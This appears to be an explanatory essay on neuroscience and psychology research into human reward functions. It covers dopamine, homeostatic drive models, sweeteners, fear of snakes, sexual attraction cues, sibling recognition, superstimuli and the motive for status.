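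Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found this pattern in monkeys in the 1990s. At first the monkeys' dopamine neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After the monkeys learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead of the juice. If the juice didn't come, firing dropped at the moment the juice was due.

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) calls the evidence that dopamine signals prediction errors extensive, but he also describes a result that complicates this account. Some dopamine neurons fire more at a cue that gives advance information about a coming reward than at one that gives none. The size of this difference predicted how strongly an animal preferred the informative cue. Information may itself be a primary reward, in which case the standard theory can accommodate the result by adding information to R.

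Other researchers have challenged the theory more directly. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Mohan Namboodiri and colleagues argued from experiments on mice that dopamine helps an animal work backward from an important event to its probable cause, rather than forward from a cue to an expected reward. In 2023, Luke Coddington, Joshua Dudman and colleagues proposed that dopamine controls how quickly mice learn from their actions, rather than signaling the error.

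This dispute matters a great deal for theories of learning, but less for whether rewards are well specified. On any of these accounts, something in the brain, represented by R in the equation, has to mark juice as important before the animal has learned anything about it. Recordings from dopamine neurons show what the brain does with R but provide little evidence about how it computes R.

### The Steering Subsystem

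Byrnes has a detailed theory of where R comes from. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his introduction to brain-like AI, he divides the brain by whether each region learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and improve only through experience. He estimates that more than 90% of the human brain learns this way, including the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, and he calls these regions the Learning Subsystem. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It contains the genetically specified reward function and sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem.

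Byrnes compares the contents of the Steering Subsystem to business logic, the programmers' term for code that carries out specific rules, such as which extra forms to attach to a company's tax return in Texas. One of the brain's rules might be to respond to a lack of food by producing hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, reducing fertility and dulling pain.

Since the cortex learns from scratch, genes can't easily attach a reward to anything stored there. For example, mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, which is often a bird of prey. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but nothing determines in advance which neurons will do so, so genes can't specify connections to them. Byrnes infers that the Steering Subsystem must have simple senses of its own. For vision, it has the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that receives signals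 from the eyes.

If Byrnes is right, an inborn reward has to have a trigger that the hypothalamus or brainstem can detect. Sweetness easily qualifies, but these regions don't represent popularity, so a reward for status would need some indirect route. He also warns against expecting each circuit to match one English word. "Status" might name the combined effects of several circuits, or one circuit might contribute to both status and friendship. An exact list of the brain's rewards could therefore include none of the five items.

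The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone endorses this division in his Asterisk essay. In 2016, he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording had already proposed that the brain's cost functions change as a person develops. Some of these functions would train perception rather than motivation. For example, a newborn's brain might use a crude inborn face detector to teach the cortex to recognise faces. On this account, genes play a large role in shaping what people learn, but reward is only one of many training signals.

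### Evidence from cell types

Researchers can now classify neurons by their active genes. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews maps of the whole mouse brain that use this method and distinguish thousands of cell types. The greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex and cerebellum contain far more neurons but mostly repeat the same few types. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially varied, and one had estimated that it might contain 1,000 types.

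Chen and Macosko argue that this is what we should expect if the brain has a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. A general learning system can grow by adding copies of the same parts, as engineers do when they enlarge an artificial neural network, whereas a system of specific inborn rules needs different hardware for different rules. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering regions can produce thirst, itching, nausea, a hunger for air and something like the experience of social isolation. In case studies of human patients, stimulating these regions has brought on despair, shame and extreme generosity.

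The variety of cells is good evidence that genes specify these regions in unusual detail. It is weaker evidence about rewards, since many of the rules are for other things. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing, for which the brainstem has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order without letting food into the airway. We therefore can't infer the number of rewards from the number of cell types. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so their interpretation isn't independent support for his, although the cell maps don't depend on either interpretation.

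The stimulation experiments are more directly relevant, and they support some rewards much better than others. Researchers have identified cells for thirst and nausea. Chen and Macosko also include compassion and curiosity among the steering subsystem's innate drives, but they don't identify any particular cells for curiosity.

A genetically built reward function can give different rewards at different times. Chen and Macosko note that the strengths of innate drives change with puberty, body fat and an animal's dominance over others. They compare this to updating the variables in a program while the code stays the same. A teenager who becomes interested in sex may have the same reward function she had as a child, with a term for sex that depends on hormones she didn't have before puberty.

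### What happens when people have enough to eat

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Computational anatomy of human values*, accepts much of this picture of the brain but thinks that human primary rewards are "extremely underspecified". He argues that they are strong when people lack food, water or shelter, but become sparse and uncoordinated once these needs are met. Most people in rich countries have these needs met nearly all the time, and they still have to decide what to do all day.

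Millidge thinks that culture fills the gap. The cortex learns to predict the world, including what other people do and approve of, so it develops a good idea of what someone in a given position *should* do. A person can then plan by asking what a good doctor or a good daughter would do, without involving any primary reward. Millidge also suggests that the cortex can influence the areas that evaluate rewards. It can stop a photograph of a snake from causing fear, and over time it may be able to make abstract ideas rewarding in their own right. He calls these additions "pseudo-primary" rewards.

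Byrnes agreed that nobody could work out from a brainstem what an adult in a rich country is trying to do with her life. But he disagreed that her primary rewards run out once she is warm and fed, because she will still care about her standing with other people. He put impressing friends in the same category as eating when hungry. Millidge granted that social status brings primary reward. He added that people gain status by living up to their society's values, so the same inborn reward can produce a monk in one place and a banker in another.

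After that concession, Byrnes and Millidge are fairly close, but they still disagree about how much of an adult's behaviour the inborn rewards explain. The surveys can't settle this. Status averaged 4.63 among people who mostly had enough to eat, which Byrnes would predict, but so would Millidge in any culture that teaches people to value status.

Calling rewards "underspecified" can also mean either that they are sparse or that genes don't fully determine them. The chess reward is exact, but it gives no guidance until the last move. If human rewards were sparse in that way, they could still be well specified, and people would have to learn from culture how to earn them. The pseudo-primary rewards are a more serious problem for the strong claim. If the cortex can make justice rewarding in itself, then a person's rewards depend partly on her upbringing, and they couldn't all be listed from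 a description of her genes.

### Whether the rewards add up to one number

Butlin gives two reasons to doubt that each person has a single reward function. The first is that people seem to learn values with more than one system. Many researchers distinguish a habit system, which repeats whatever has worked before, from a planning system, which works out the consequences of each option. If the two learn from different rewards, a person has at least two reward functions. But it is far from certain that they do, because two systems can learn from the same rewards by different methods.

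Butlin's other reason is that reinforcement learning may be the wrong model of how people value things. He cites *Where does value come from?* (2019), in which Juechems and Summerfield describe what they call the "reward paradox". A program learning to play Ms. Pac-Man receives points through a dedicated channel, but an animal in a forest has only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out for itself how good the apple is.

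Byrnes's theory says that evolution built a system that turns sensations into rewards. Juechems and Summerfield accept that such mechanisms exist for needs like hunger and fatigue, but they doubt that the same approach explains why a hamburger is worth less to someone nervous about an exam or to a committed vegetarian.

They propose that the brain represents desired states, or *setpoints*, along several dimensions at once, and that reward is progress toward them. If θ is a person's current state, θ* her setpoint and θ′ her state after an action, then

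reward = ‖θ* − θ‖ − ‖θ* − θ′‖

where the bars mean distance. Suppose that she is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. Her distance from the setpoint is √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of water brings it down to √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, a reward of 0.76, while one unit of food brings it down to √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.47, a reward of 0.53. She should drink first. Once she has had all the water she needs, another unit takes her past the setpoint and has a reward of about −0.16.

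Laboratory experiments rarely distinguish this theory from the ordinary one. A researcher typically keeps a monkey thirsty, rewards it with water and ends the session when it no longer wants to work. As long as the monkey lacks only water, progress toward the setpoint is equivalent to the amount of water it receives, so a single-number reward fits the data well. The two theories' predictions differ when an animal has several needs at once or has nearly satisfied one of them.

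Juechems and Summerfield stress that rewards have many dimensions, which is a reason not to treat a glass of water as having a fixed reward. But their formula still produces a single number. Something in the brain presumably has to do the same, because an animal that is both hungry and frightened can't eat and run at once. Chen and Macosko think the steering subsystem does this by converting very different needs into a common currency of pleasure, pain and drive.

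A more radical part of the proposal is that people *learn* new setpoints, for things like financial stability, professional status and moral worth. This would explain why people work so hard to finish a puzzle or climb a mountain when the only reward seems to be finishing. It might also help explain why Pick and colleagues found in the surveys that people who put more weight on finding a partner were less satisfied with their lives, since a motive would be strongest when someone is far from a setpoint. But loneliness would produce the same result without any setpoints, and on the ordinary theory the climber may have learned to expect admiration at the top. Juechems and Summerfield need to explain how new setpoints form and why they form for some things and not others.

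### Choosing one's own goals

Gershman also doubts that one fixed reward function guides people. He proposes a model in which an agent picks a goal and then receives a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore chooses its own reward function and needs a higher-level rule for choosing. Gershman calls this rule a *subjective function* because it depends on the state of the agent as well as on the world.

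The rule he studies is to choose goals that will turn out better than expected. For a goal g, this is

U(g) = V(g) − V̂(g)

where V is the value that the agent will actually get from pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that value. For someone who has just taken up juggling, V might be 8 and V̂ only 5, so U is 3 and juggling is attractive. When she has mastered it, her estimate is accurate and U falls to 0, so she looks for something else. Goals that are far too hard also score close to 0, because she would make no progress. An agent that cared only about reaching goals would keep choosing the nearest easy one.

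Gershman draws on experiments with four- and five-year-olds in a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and others high enough that the children had to jump. When an adult told them to fetch a pencil, most took an easy one. When the adult suggested playing a game to get the pencil, they tended to choose the high ones. Adults also adopt goals like this. For example, one man holds a Guinness record for visiting 46,495 pubs. People pursue such goals efficiently once they have adopted them, but it is hard to see which primary reward led them to choose those goals.

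These examples fit Gershman's rule, but they also fit an inborn reward for learning, which other researchers have proposed and which could be added to the list. Gershman hasn't yet turned his framework into a practical algorithm. It also barely covers food or pain, where people don't seem free to choose what is rewarding. He points out that an agent completely free to choose its rewards could decide to enjoy falling off a cliff, and would soon die.

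Gershman concedes that one can always rewrite a model like his as an ordinary one with a single reward function, by treating everything about the agent that affects its choice of goals as part of its state. The same method works for hunger, setpoints and the vegetarian's view of hamburgers. Whether a person has one reward function therefore depends partly on what one counts as part of her state. The strong claim requires a function that is short enough for genes to encode and that stays the same while she learns. One of Gershman's examples is the decision to have a baby, which he thinks radically changes what a person finds rewarding. This is compatible with the strong claim if an inborn rule, perhaps one that responds to hormones or to the sight of the infant, already specified the change, but not if the new rewards came from what she learned as a parent.

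## Food, safety and sex: rewards triggered by cues

No sense organ detects nutrition, danger or fertility directly, so selection could only attach the rewards for food, safety and sex to *cues*, detectable features that correlated with fitness in ancestral conditions. Sweetness is a cue to calories, and a dark shape expanding overhead is a cue to a bird of prey. These rewards are the closest to the senses, so if scientists can specify the target of any human reward, it should be one of these. To do so exactly, they would have to describe its cue. The reward misfires when the cue appears without the thing it used to indicate.

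### Hunger as a distance

Bread is worth more to someone who has skipped lunch, so the reward for eating it can't be a fixed number. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the fact that the body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar close to preferred levels, or set points. They define *drive* as the distance between the body's current state H and its set points H*:

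D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum covers all the bodily variables, and the constants n and m control how steeply drive rises. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Juechems and Summerfield's formula for progress toward setpoints has the same form but uses straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, so large shortfalls are disproportionately bad. For example, if n is 4, m is 2, and a woman whose only need is food is 4 units short, her drive is 4² = 16. One unit of food lowers her drive to 9, giving a reward of 7. The next three units give rewards of 5, 3 and 1, and a fifth takes her past the setpoint and gives a reward of −1. With straight-line distance, each of the first four units would give a reward of 1, however hungry she was.

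The reward from food also depends on her other needs. If she is also 4 units short of water, the first unit of food reduces her drive from about 22.6 to 18.4, a reward of only 4.3. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments that fit this pattern, including some in which hunger suppressed animals' sexual behaviour.

A reward for reducing drive seems to invite a trick, which is to go hungry on purpose so that the next meal is more rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin prove that this doesn't pay if later rewards count for less. In Sutton and Barto's step-by-step notation, with a discount rate γ below 1, the total discounted reward works out as

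D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where Dₜ is the drive at step t. Nobody can change the starting drive D₀, so the only way to get more reward is to keep later drives low. For example, if the woman lets her shortfall grow from 2 units to 3 and then eats one unit, her drive goes from 4 to 9 and back to 4. She gets a reward of −5 followed by one of 5, and with γ at 0.9 the total is −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5.

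Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object that bodily variables have lethal limits, which makes a need more like a condition to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. Suppose an animal needs as much food as it can get while keeping its daily risk of death to 1%. If foraging carries a 2% risk and staying in the burrow carries none, it should forage half the time. An agent that maximised a single reward would never need to mix the two, because always foraging or never foraging would do at least as well.

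It isn't clear that animals have risk budgets of this kind, and a drive that rose steeply near the lethal limit would make them cautious in much the same way. Hamidi and Deacon also point out that homeostatic theories don't explain where the set points come from and leave that to evolutionary theory. The formula does leave this out, but that doesn't make it a worse account of what the brain rewards.

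### Sweeteners

Digestion is too slow for the brain to wait and measure how much a mouthful has reduced a shortfall. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates K from taste and smell and computes the reward from that estimate. They describe an experiment in which thirsty birds pecked a key for water. When a new key delivered water to the mouth, the birds switched to it and pecked until they had drunk enough. When the new key delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, they never switched to it, because the reward came from sensing the water. Yet in related tests, the birds stopped after the same total amount of water whichever way it reached them, so water ended their thirst even when it bypassed the mouth.

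On this account, an artificial sweetener causes a wrong estimate. If a diet cola tasted like one unit of food, the hungry woman would get a reward of 7, but her drive would stay at 16.

The gut also detects sugar. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2022) describes cells in the lining of the mouse intestine that signal the brain through the vagus nerve. These cells respond to both sugar and the sweetener sucralose, but they use different chemical messengers for the two, and mice need the sugar signal to prefer sugar. According to the review *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, mice learn to prefer sugar to an equally sweet sweetener within 48 hours. Silencing nerve cells on the route from gut to brain prevents this learning but leaves the inborn attraction to sweetness intact. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that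 even mice without sweet receptors come to prefer sugar, and that mice also come to prefer fat through signals from the gut.

Sugar alone triggers at least two rewards, a fast one for its taste and a slower one for something in the intestine. The slower one doesn't measure calories either. Buchanan and colleagues found that the vagus nerve responded to a sugar-like molecule that cells absorb but can't use for energy, and did not respond to fructose, which does supply energy. The gut cells seem to detect certain molecules as a particular transporter carries them in, which is a better cue to calories than sweetness.

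The evidence from people is more limited. Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues (2025), in *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation*, gave 75 young adults a sugar drink, a sucralose drink and plain water on different days. Participants were hungrier after sucralose than after sugar, but no hungrier than after water, so sucralose seems to have failed to relieve hunger rather than caused it. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the animal experiments don't show that separate signals for sweetness and calories determine what children choose to eat.

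### The Dead Sea salt experiment

In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the reward for a food changes as soon as the body's needs change. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether the appeal of a learned cue changes just as quickly. Each time a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a device soon squirted water about three times as salty as seawater into a rat's mouth. The rats found the salty water disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing.

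After at least 50 of these pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The next day the researchers presented the levers without salt water. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although they had always found such strong salt disgusting. The other two levers became no more attractive. Once the rats' sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

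Under the simplest learning models, the lever's value was negative because it had always led to a nasty taste, and should have stayed negative until the rats tasted salt again and found it good. Their brains must instead have worked out a new value by combining what they knew about the lever with what their bodies now lacked.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes suggests that the learned part of the brain predicts salt whether or not the rat needs it, and an inborn circuit treats that prediction as good when sodium is low. The reward would then follow a conditional rule that genes could plausibly encode. Byrnes admits there is a less interesting explanation, which is that the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty food, and generalised from that.

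Rats don't always adjust so quickly. In an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they favoured the lever over the chain only if they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty.

Byrnes suspects that the difference is mainly due to delay. The salt water arrived the moment the lever withdrew, whereas the rats had to walk over to get their sugar water. Balleine had similarly noticed in 1992 that rats that had learned to press a lever when hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but didn't open the flap covering the food. Dickinson once made the same mistake on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and felt nauseous only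 when he got close to the stalls.

If Byrnes is right, inborn circuits respond mainly to what seems about to happen, and learned values guide the longer plans that lead up to it. A person could therefore spend half an hour pursuing something that her brain will no longer reward.

### Drugs that reduce appetite

Robinson and Berridge's injections made well-fed rats seek salt as if they lacked it. Some weight-loss drugs do roughly the opposite by imitating hormones that the gut releases after a meal. Martin, Carmichael and colleagues (2025), in *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, tested one of these drugs, tirzepatide, against an older drug and a placebo in 114 adults. Several of the researchers worked for tirzepatide's manufacturer, Eli Lilly. At lunches where participants could eat as much as they liked, people on tirzepatide typically ate 59% less after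 three weeks than at the start, and 72% less after six weeks. The placebo group's intake hardly changed.

People on tirzepatide also reported less hunger and fewer cravings for sweet, fatty and starchy foods, but not for fruit and vegetables. Their scores for deliberately restraining their eating did not differ significantly from the placebo group's. The drug therefore seems to have made food less attractive rather than strengthened their willpower. Nausea was a common side effect, but few people reported it on the days of the test lunches.

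In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a drug that made the body register a shortfall of 1 unit instead of 4 would cut the reward for the next unit of food from 7 to 1. This fits the smaller lunches, but the model uses one number for both how much people want food and how much they enjoy it. The review *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* concludes that drugs in this family reduce the motivation to eat without greatly reducing how much people like food. Robinson and Berridge measured wanting in their rats by approaches to the lever and liking by tongue movements.

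The effect on appetite may also fade. *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation* describes a study in which semaglutide, a related drug, suppressed appetite more than a placebo after 20 weeks. At weeks 40 and 60, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The drug may still have been working, since people who have lost weight usually become hungrier.

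### Pain and false alarms

Animals have a collection of detectors for particular kinds of harm, rather than a single measure of safety comparable to blood sugar level. The most basic detectors produce pain. In 2006, James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and colleagues described children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain because of mutations in a single gene. All had injured their lips or tongues by biting them. The researchers had first heard of a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals for street audiences. He died at about 14 after jumping off a roof.

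These children could see and understand injury, but that evidently didn't replace a built-in penalty for it. Researchers can also describe some of pain's triggers at the molecular level. One receptor opens at temperatures above about 43°C, and capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, opens it too, so a harmless chilli sets off a detector for burns. Some people come to enjoy chillies, so even such an exact trigger doesn't determine what a person will want.

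Pain usually arrives once damage has begun, but a mouse that flees from an expanding shadow is responding to an earlier and less reliable cue, and most of the time there may be no hawk. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares such defences to smoke detectors, which people set to go off too often because missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm. If fleeing reduces a mouse's fitness by 1 unit and failing to flee from a real hawk reduces it by 100, the mouse should flee whenever the chance of a hawk is above 1%. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 escapes are unnecessary. Frequent false alarms are therefore not enough to show that a threat detector is badly designed.

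### Snakes and spiders

Samuelson and Swinkels's model explains why an inborn fear of snakes would have been useful, but the evidence that people have one is mixed. In the 1980s, Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found that rhesus monkeys born in the wild were terrified of snakes, while monkeys born in the laboratory were not. The laboratory monkeys became afraid after watching wild-born monkeys react to a snake. Cook and Mineka then edited videotapes so that a monkey appeared to panic at either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys who watched the tapes learned to fear the snake but not the flowers.

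On this evidence, monkeys readily learn to fear snakes from others but aren't born with the fear. Human infants seem similar. Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues reported in 2017 that six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders than of flowers, and more at snakes than at fish. Wider pupils indicate arousal, which could equally be interest or fear. Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue found that babies looked longer at films of snakes than of other animals when they heard a frightened voice, but otherwise showed no particular fear of the snakes.

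Speed in a visual search is poor evidence that a fear is inborn. Adults pick out snakes quickly from a grid of harmless objects, which some psychologists take as a sign of an inborn detector. But adults in similar experiments found guns about as quickly, and selection can't have prepared anyone for guns. The monkey experiments are much better evidence, because the laboratory monkeys had no earlier experience of either snakes or flowers. These experiments support an inborn bias in what animals learn to fear, which is a weaker claim than an inborn penalty for seeing a snake.

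### A spider that is out of sight

People also fear threats they can't see. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses the example of someone with an inborn detector for large spiders, so that seeing one brings a negative reward. A spider she knows is behind the sofa may be just as dangerous, but no inborn detector can register it because she can't see it.

An ordinary reinforcement learner would handle this badly. Suppose that each moment of seeing the spider brings a reward of −5. When she first looks away, her situation still resembles seeing the spider, so she might expect a reward of −3. She gets 0 instead, and each further moment of looking away moves her estimate closer to 0. Eventually she learns to close her eyes when she sees a spider. Being bitten would correct her, but an inborn fear is supposed to protect her without her having to be bitten first.

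Byrnes proposes that the brain generalises before it computes the reward. A predictor takes the person's thoughts as input and learns which ones usually accompany the detector's signal. The thought of a spider behind the sofa resembles the thought of a spider in plain view, so the predictor responds to both. If its response to the hidden spider is 60% as strong, and inborn circuits treat that response as a trigger, she gets a real reward of −3 as long as she believes the spider is there. Her estimate therefore stays at −3, and she goes to find a jar.

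The predictor learns from the inborn detector, which doesn't respond when a spider is hidden. The predictor should therefore learn to ignore hidden spiders, so something must prevent this. Byrnes sketches two possible solutions for other instincts in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. An inborn circuit might train a predictor only during a short period early in life, or it might use the predictor's output instead of correcting it. Nobody has shown that either happens with spiders.

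If something like this proposal is correct, inborn rewards can respond to beliefs. Someone who learns by telephone that a fire has started near her house can be frightened immediately, with no smoke in the room. Genes could then reward many more things, including some that no sense organ detects. But the trigger would be much harder to specify, because it would depend on what a person believes and on which of her thoughts her brain treats as similar.

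### Cues of fertility

Pleasure from sexual touch has a fairly definite trigger, but people also have to be attracted to someone before any touch. They can't see fertility directly, but in women it depends heavily on age, so evolutionary psychologists expect men to be attracted to visible signs of youth and health. David Buss surveyed people in 33 countries in the 1980s, and in all 37 of his samples men preferred wives younger than themselves.

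Douglas Kenrick and colleagues found in 1996 that teenage boys were most attracted to women a few years older than they were, although the boys didn't expect the interest to be mutual. Attraction to signs of fertility would explain this. A custom in which husbands are older and richer could explain why men prefer younger women, but not why teenage boys prefer older ones.

Attempts to identify a more specific cue have been less successful. In 1993, Devendra Singh reported that men preferred drawings of women whose waists measured about 70% of their hips, and argued that this shape indicates health and fertility. In 1998, Douglas Yu and Glenn Shepard showed similar drawings to men in an isolated Matsigenka community in Peru, who preferred heavier women with less defined waists. Matsigenka men with more outside contact had preferences closer to those of Americans. In 2018, William Lassek and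 Steven Gaulin reviewed data from well-nourished populations and found no evidence that women with the slimmest waists were more fertile. A narrow waist might still be a cue to youth, or to not having had children, but nobody has established that genes specify a preferred ratio.

Even an animal's preference for its own species can depend on learning. In the 1990s, Keith Kendrick and colleagues had sheep raise newborn goats and goats raise newborn sheep. As adults, the males strongly preferred to mate with their foster mother's species, even after three years of living only with their own. If genes don't determine a goat's attraction to goats, a good deal of human attraction may depend on experience too. People differ from goats in many ways, but most human infants also grow up among their own species, so there would have been little selection pressure for an innate preference for humans.

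### Recognising siblings

Inbreeding makes harmful inherited conditions more likely, so selection should also have favoured a lack of attraction to close relatives. That requires some way of recognising them. Goslings similarly need to recognise their mothers. They follow whatever prominent object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. This is nearly always their mother, but goslings separated from her have become attached to boots and boxes.

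In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live together as young children don't become attracted to each other. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups. Joseph Shepher found that only 14 of nearly 3,000 marriages among people raised this way were between members of the same group. None of those 14 couples had been together throughout their first six years. In Taiwan, Arthur Wolf studied marriages in which the bride's future parents-in-law had adopted her as a young girl and raised her with their son. These couples had fewer children and divorced more often than others, especially when the girl had arrived before the age of three.

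In *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides tried to identify the cues people use to recognise siblings. They surveyed about 600 people, measuring altruism by recent favours and willingness to donate a kidney. They also asked how disgusting people would find sex with each sibling. They expected two cues to matter. An older child can see her mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is her sibling. A younger child can't have seen her older brother's infancy, so she has to rely on how long they have lived together.

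The answers fitted this account. Among people without the stronger cue, those who had lived with a sibling longer were more altruistic toward that sibling and more disgusted at the thought of sex with them. Among people with the stronger cue, who had seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby, both responses were high regardless of how long they had lived together. Growing affection doesn't explain why years together increase disgust, or why they stop mattering when the stronger cue is present, though it might explain why they increase altruism.

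Some evidence casts doubt on the idea that growing up together prevents sexual attraction. In 2009, Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai reported interviews with 60 people raised in kibbutzim. Many remembered being attracted to members of their own group, and few described any disgust. Shor and Simchai argued that social pressure within these close groups discouraged relationships. Girls adopted in Taiwan also often came from poor families, which could have harmed their marriages, although that doesn't easily explain why age at adoption mattered. Lieberman and Thalma Lobel studied people from kibbutzim again in 2012 and found that those who had spent more years together reported more aversion to sex with each other. Both sets of findings could be right if growing up together weakens attraction without eliminating it.

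Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides's account is specific enough to write down, but one of its inputs is complicated. To notice that her mother is caring for a newborn, a child has to recognise her mother, a baby and the relationship between them. These are learned concepts, and Byrnes calls the difficulty of connecting inborn circuits to them the symbol grounding problem. A complete description of the trigger would have to include a solution.

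### Superstimuli

Biologists can find out which cue triggers an animal's behavior by exaggerating one feature at a time. Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at a red spot on a parent's yellow bill. Tinbergen and his colleague Albert Perdeck found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. The rod is a *superstimulus*, an artificial object that triggers a response more strongly than the natural object the response evolved for. In Western Australia, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and shiny like a female but far larger, with small bumps like those on her wing cases.

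Such mistakes are possible because a trigger only has to work on the objects that an animal's ancestors encountered. If no gull ever had a bill like a striped rod, selection had no opportunity to make chicks ignore such a rod. Similarly, pornography can trigger sexual reward without a partner, and contraception separates sex from having children. By the strict definition, pornographic pictures are superstimuli only if they are more rewarding than partners, and the fact that they trigger reward doesn't show that they are.

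For food, Keramati and Gutkin represent the effect by adding a bonus T to the reward for very palatable foods:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

Suppose T is 2 and the woman has just reached her set point. Another unit of food would normally bring a reward of −1, but with the bonus it brings −1 + 2 = 1, so she eats it. The unit after that would bring −3 + 2 = −1, so she stops, one unit past what she needs. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, agents with palatable food also settled above the set point. The theory describes overeating but doesn't explain it, because it doesn't determine which foods have a bonus or how large the bonus is.

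People may also overeat modern food for reasons other than better taste. In a 2019 study, Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a research hospital for a month, eating ultra-processed food for two weeks and minimally processed food for the other two. The researchers matched the meals offered for calories, sugar, fat and fibre. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet but rated the two diets equally pleasant. They ate the processed food faster, and it might have reached the gut in a form that left them less full. If so, the overeating involved the signals that end a meal as well as the reward for taste.

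Of the three motives, food has the most exact triggers. Researchers have identified receptors for sweetness and a transporter for glucose in the gut, and how rewarding salt is depends on the body's sodium level. For safety, pain has comparably exact triggers, but the evidence on snakes supports only a bias in learning. For sexual attraction, youth is a plausible cue, but no one has found a reliable formula. Writing down the reward function would therefore require several entries for food, a longer list for safety, and an account of how experience determines what genes leave unspecified about sexual attraction.

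## Status: one motive or several

People gain status through different skills in different communities, such as hunting in one and skateboarding in another. Status also has no taste, sound or fixed appearance. Evolution could build in a reward for sweetness because the tongue detects it, but no sense organ could identify who will count as important where a child grows up. People still work out the local ranking and may spend years trying to rise in it. If evolution gave them a reward for status, its trigger must be quite unlike those for food and pain.

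### Prestige and dominance

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. Status differs from power and from being liked. A supervisor who got his job through an uncle can fire people who don't respect him, and people can love a friend without deferring to her. The basis for status also depends on the group. Anderson and colleagues cite a university research team where status came from technical skill and had nothing to do with income.

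Other researchers call this kind of status *prestige* and distinguish it from *dominance*. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich describe dominance as the part of a hierarchy that arises from aggression, threats and intimidation. Many animals have dominance hierarchies. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that prestige evolved later, once our ancestors depended on skills they learned from one another. A novice learns more by staying close to the best toolmaker, and she defers to the toolmaker in return for that access.

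In 2013, Joey Cheng and colleagues put 191 students into small groups of strangers and asked each group to agree on which items a crew stranded on the Moon would need most. Students had more influence on their group's answer if the others found them intimidating or respected them for their ability, but the others liked only the respected ones. Eye tracking showed that 59 other people who watched clips of the discussions looked longer at both types of influential student.

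People can therefore gain rank in at least two ways, and a person could enjoy one without enjoying the other. Anderson and colleagues leave dominance out of their review because few scholars, if any, have proposed a basic need to influence people through fear. Byrnes is an exception, suggesting in *Social status part 2/2* that people have one inborn drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, and no separate drive to lead.

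### The evidence for a status motive

Anderson and colleagues set four conditions for calling a motive fundamental. The motive should drive many kinds of behaviour, and satisfying it should affect long-term well-being and health as well as passing moods. It should also appear in people of different cultures, ages and personalities, and it shouldn't be a by-product of another motive.

They find support for all four. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, one standard deviation more status went with about 0.45 standard deviations more well-being. Business students became happier if their status rose after they graduated and started jobs, and less happy if it fell. A survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries found that feeling respected predicted people's positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of any other need it measured. The link remained after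 the researchers accounted for people's sense of belonging.

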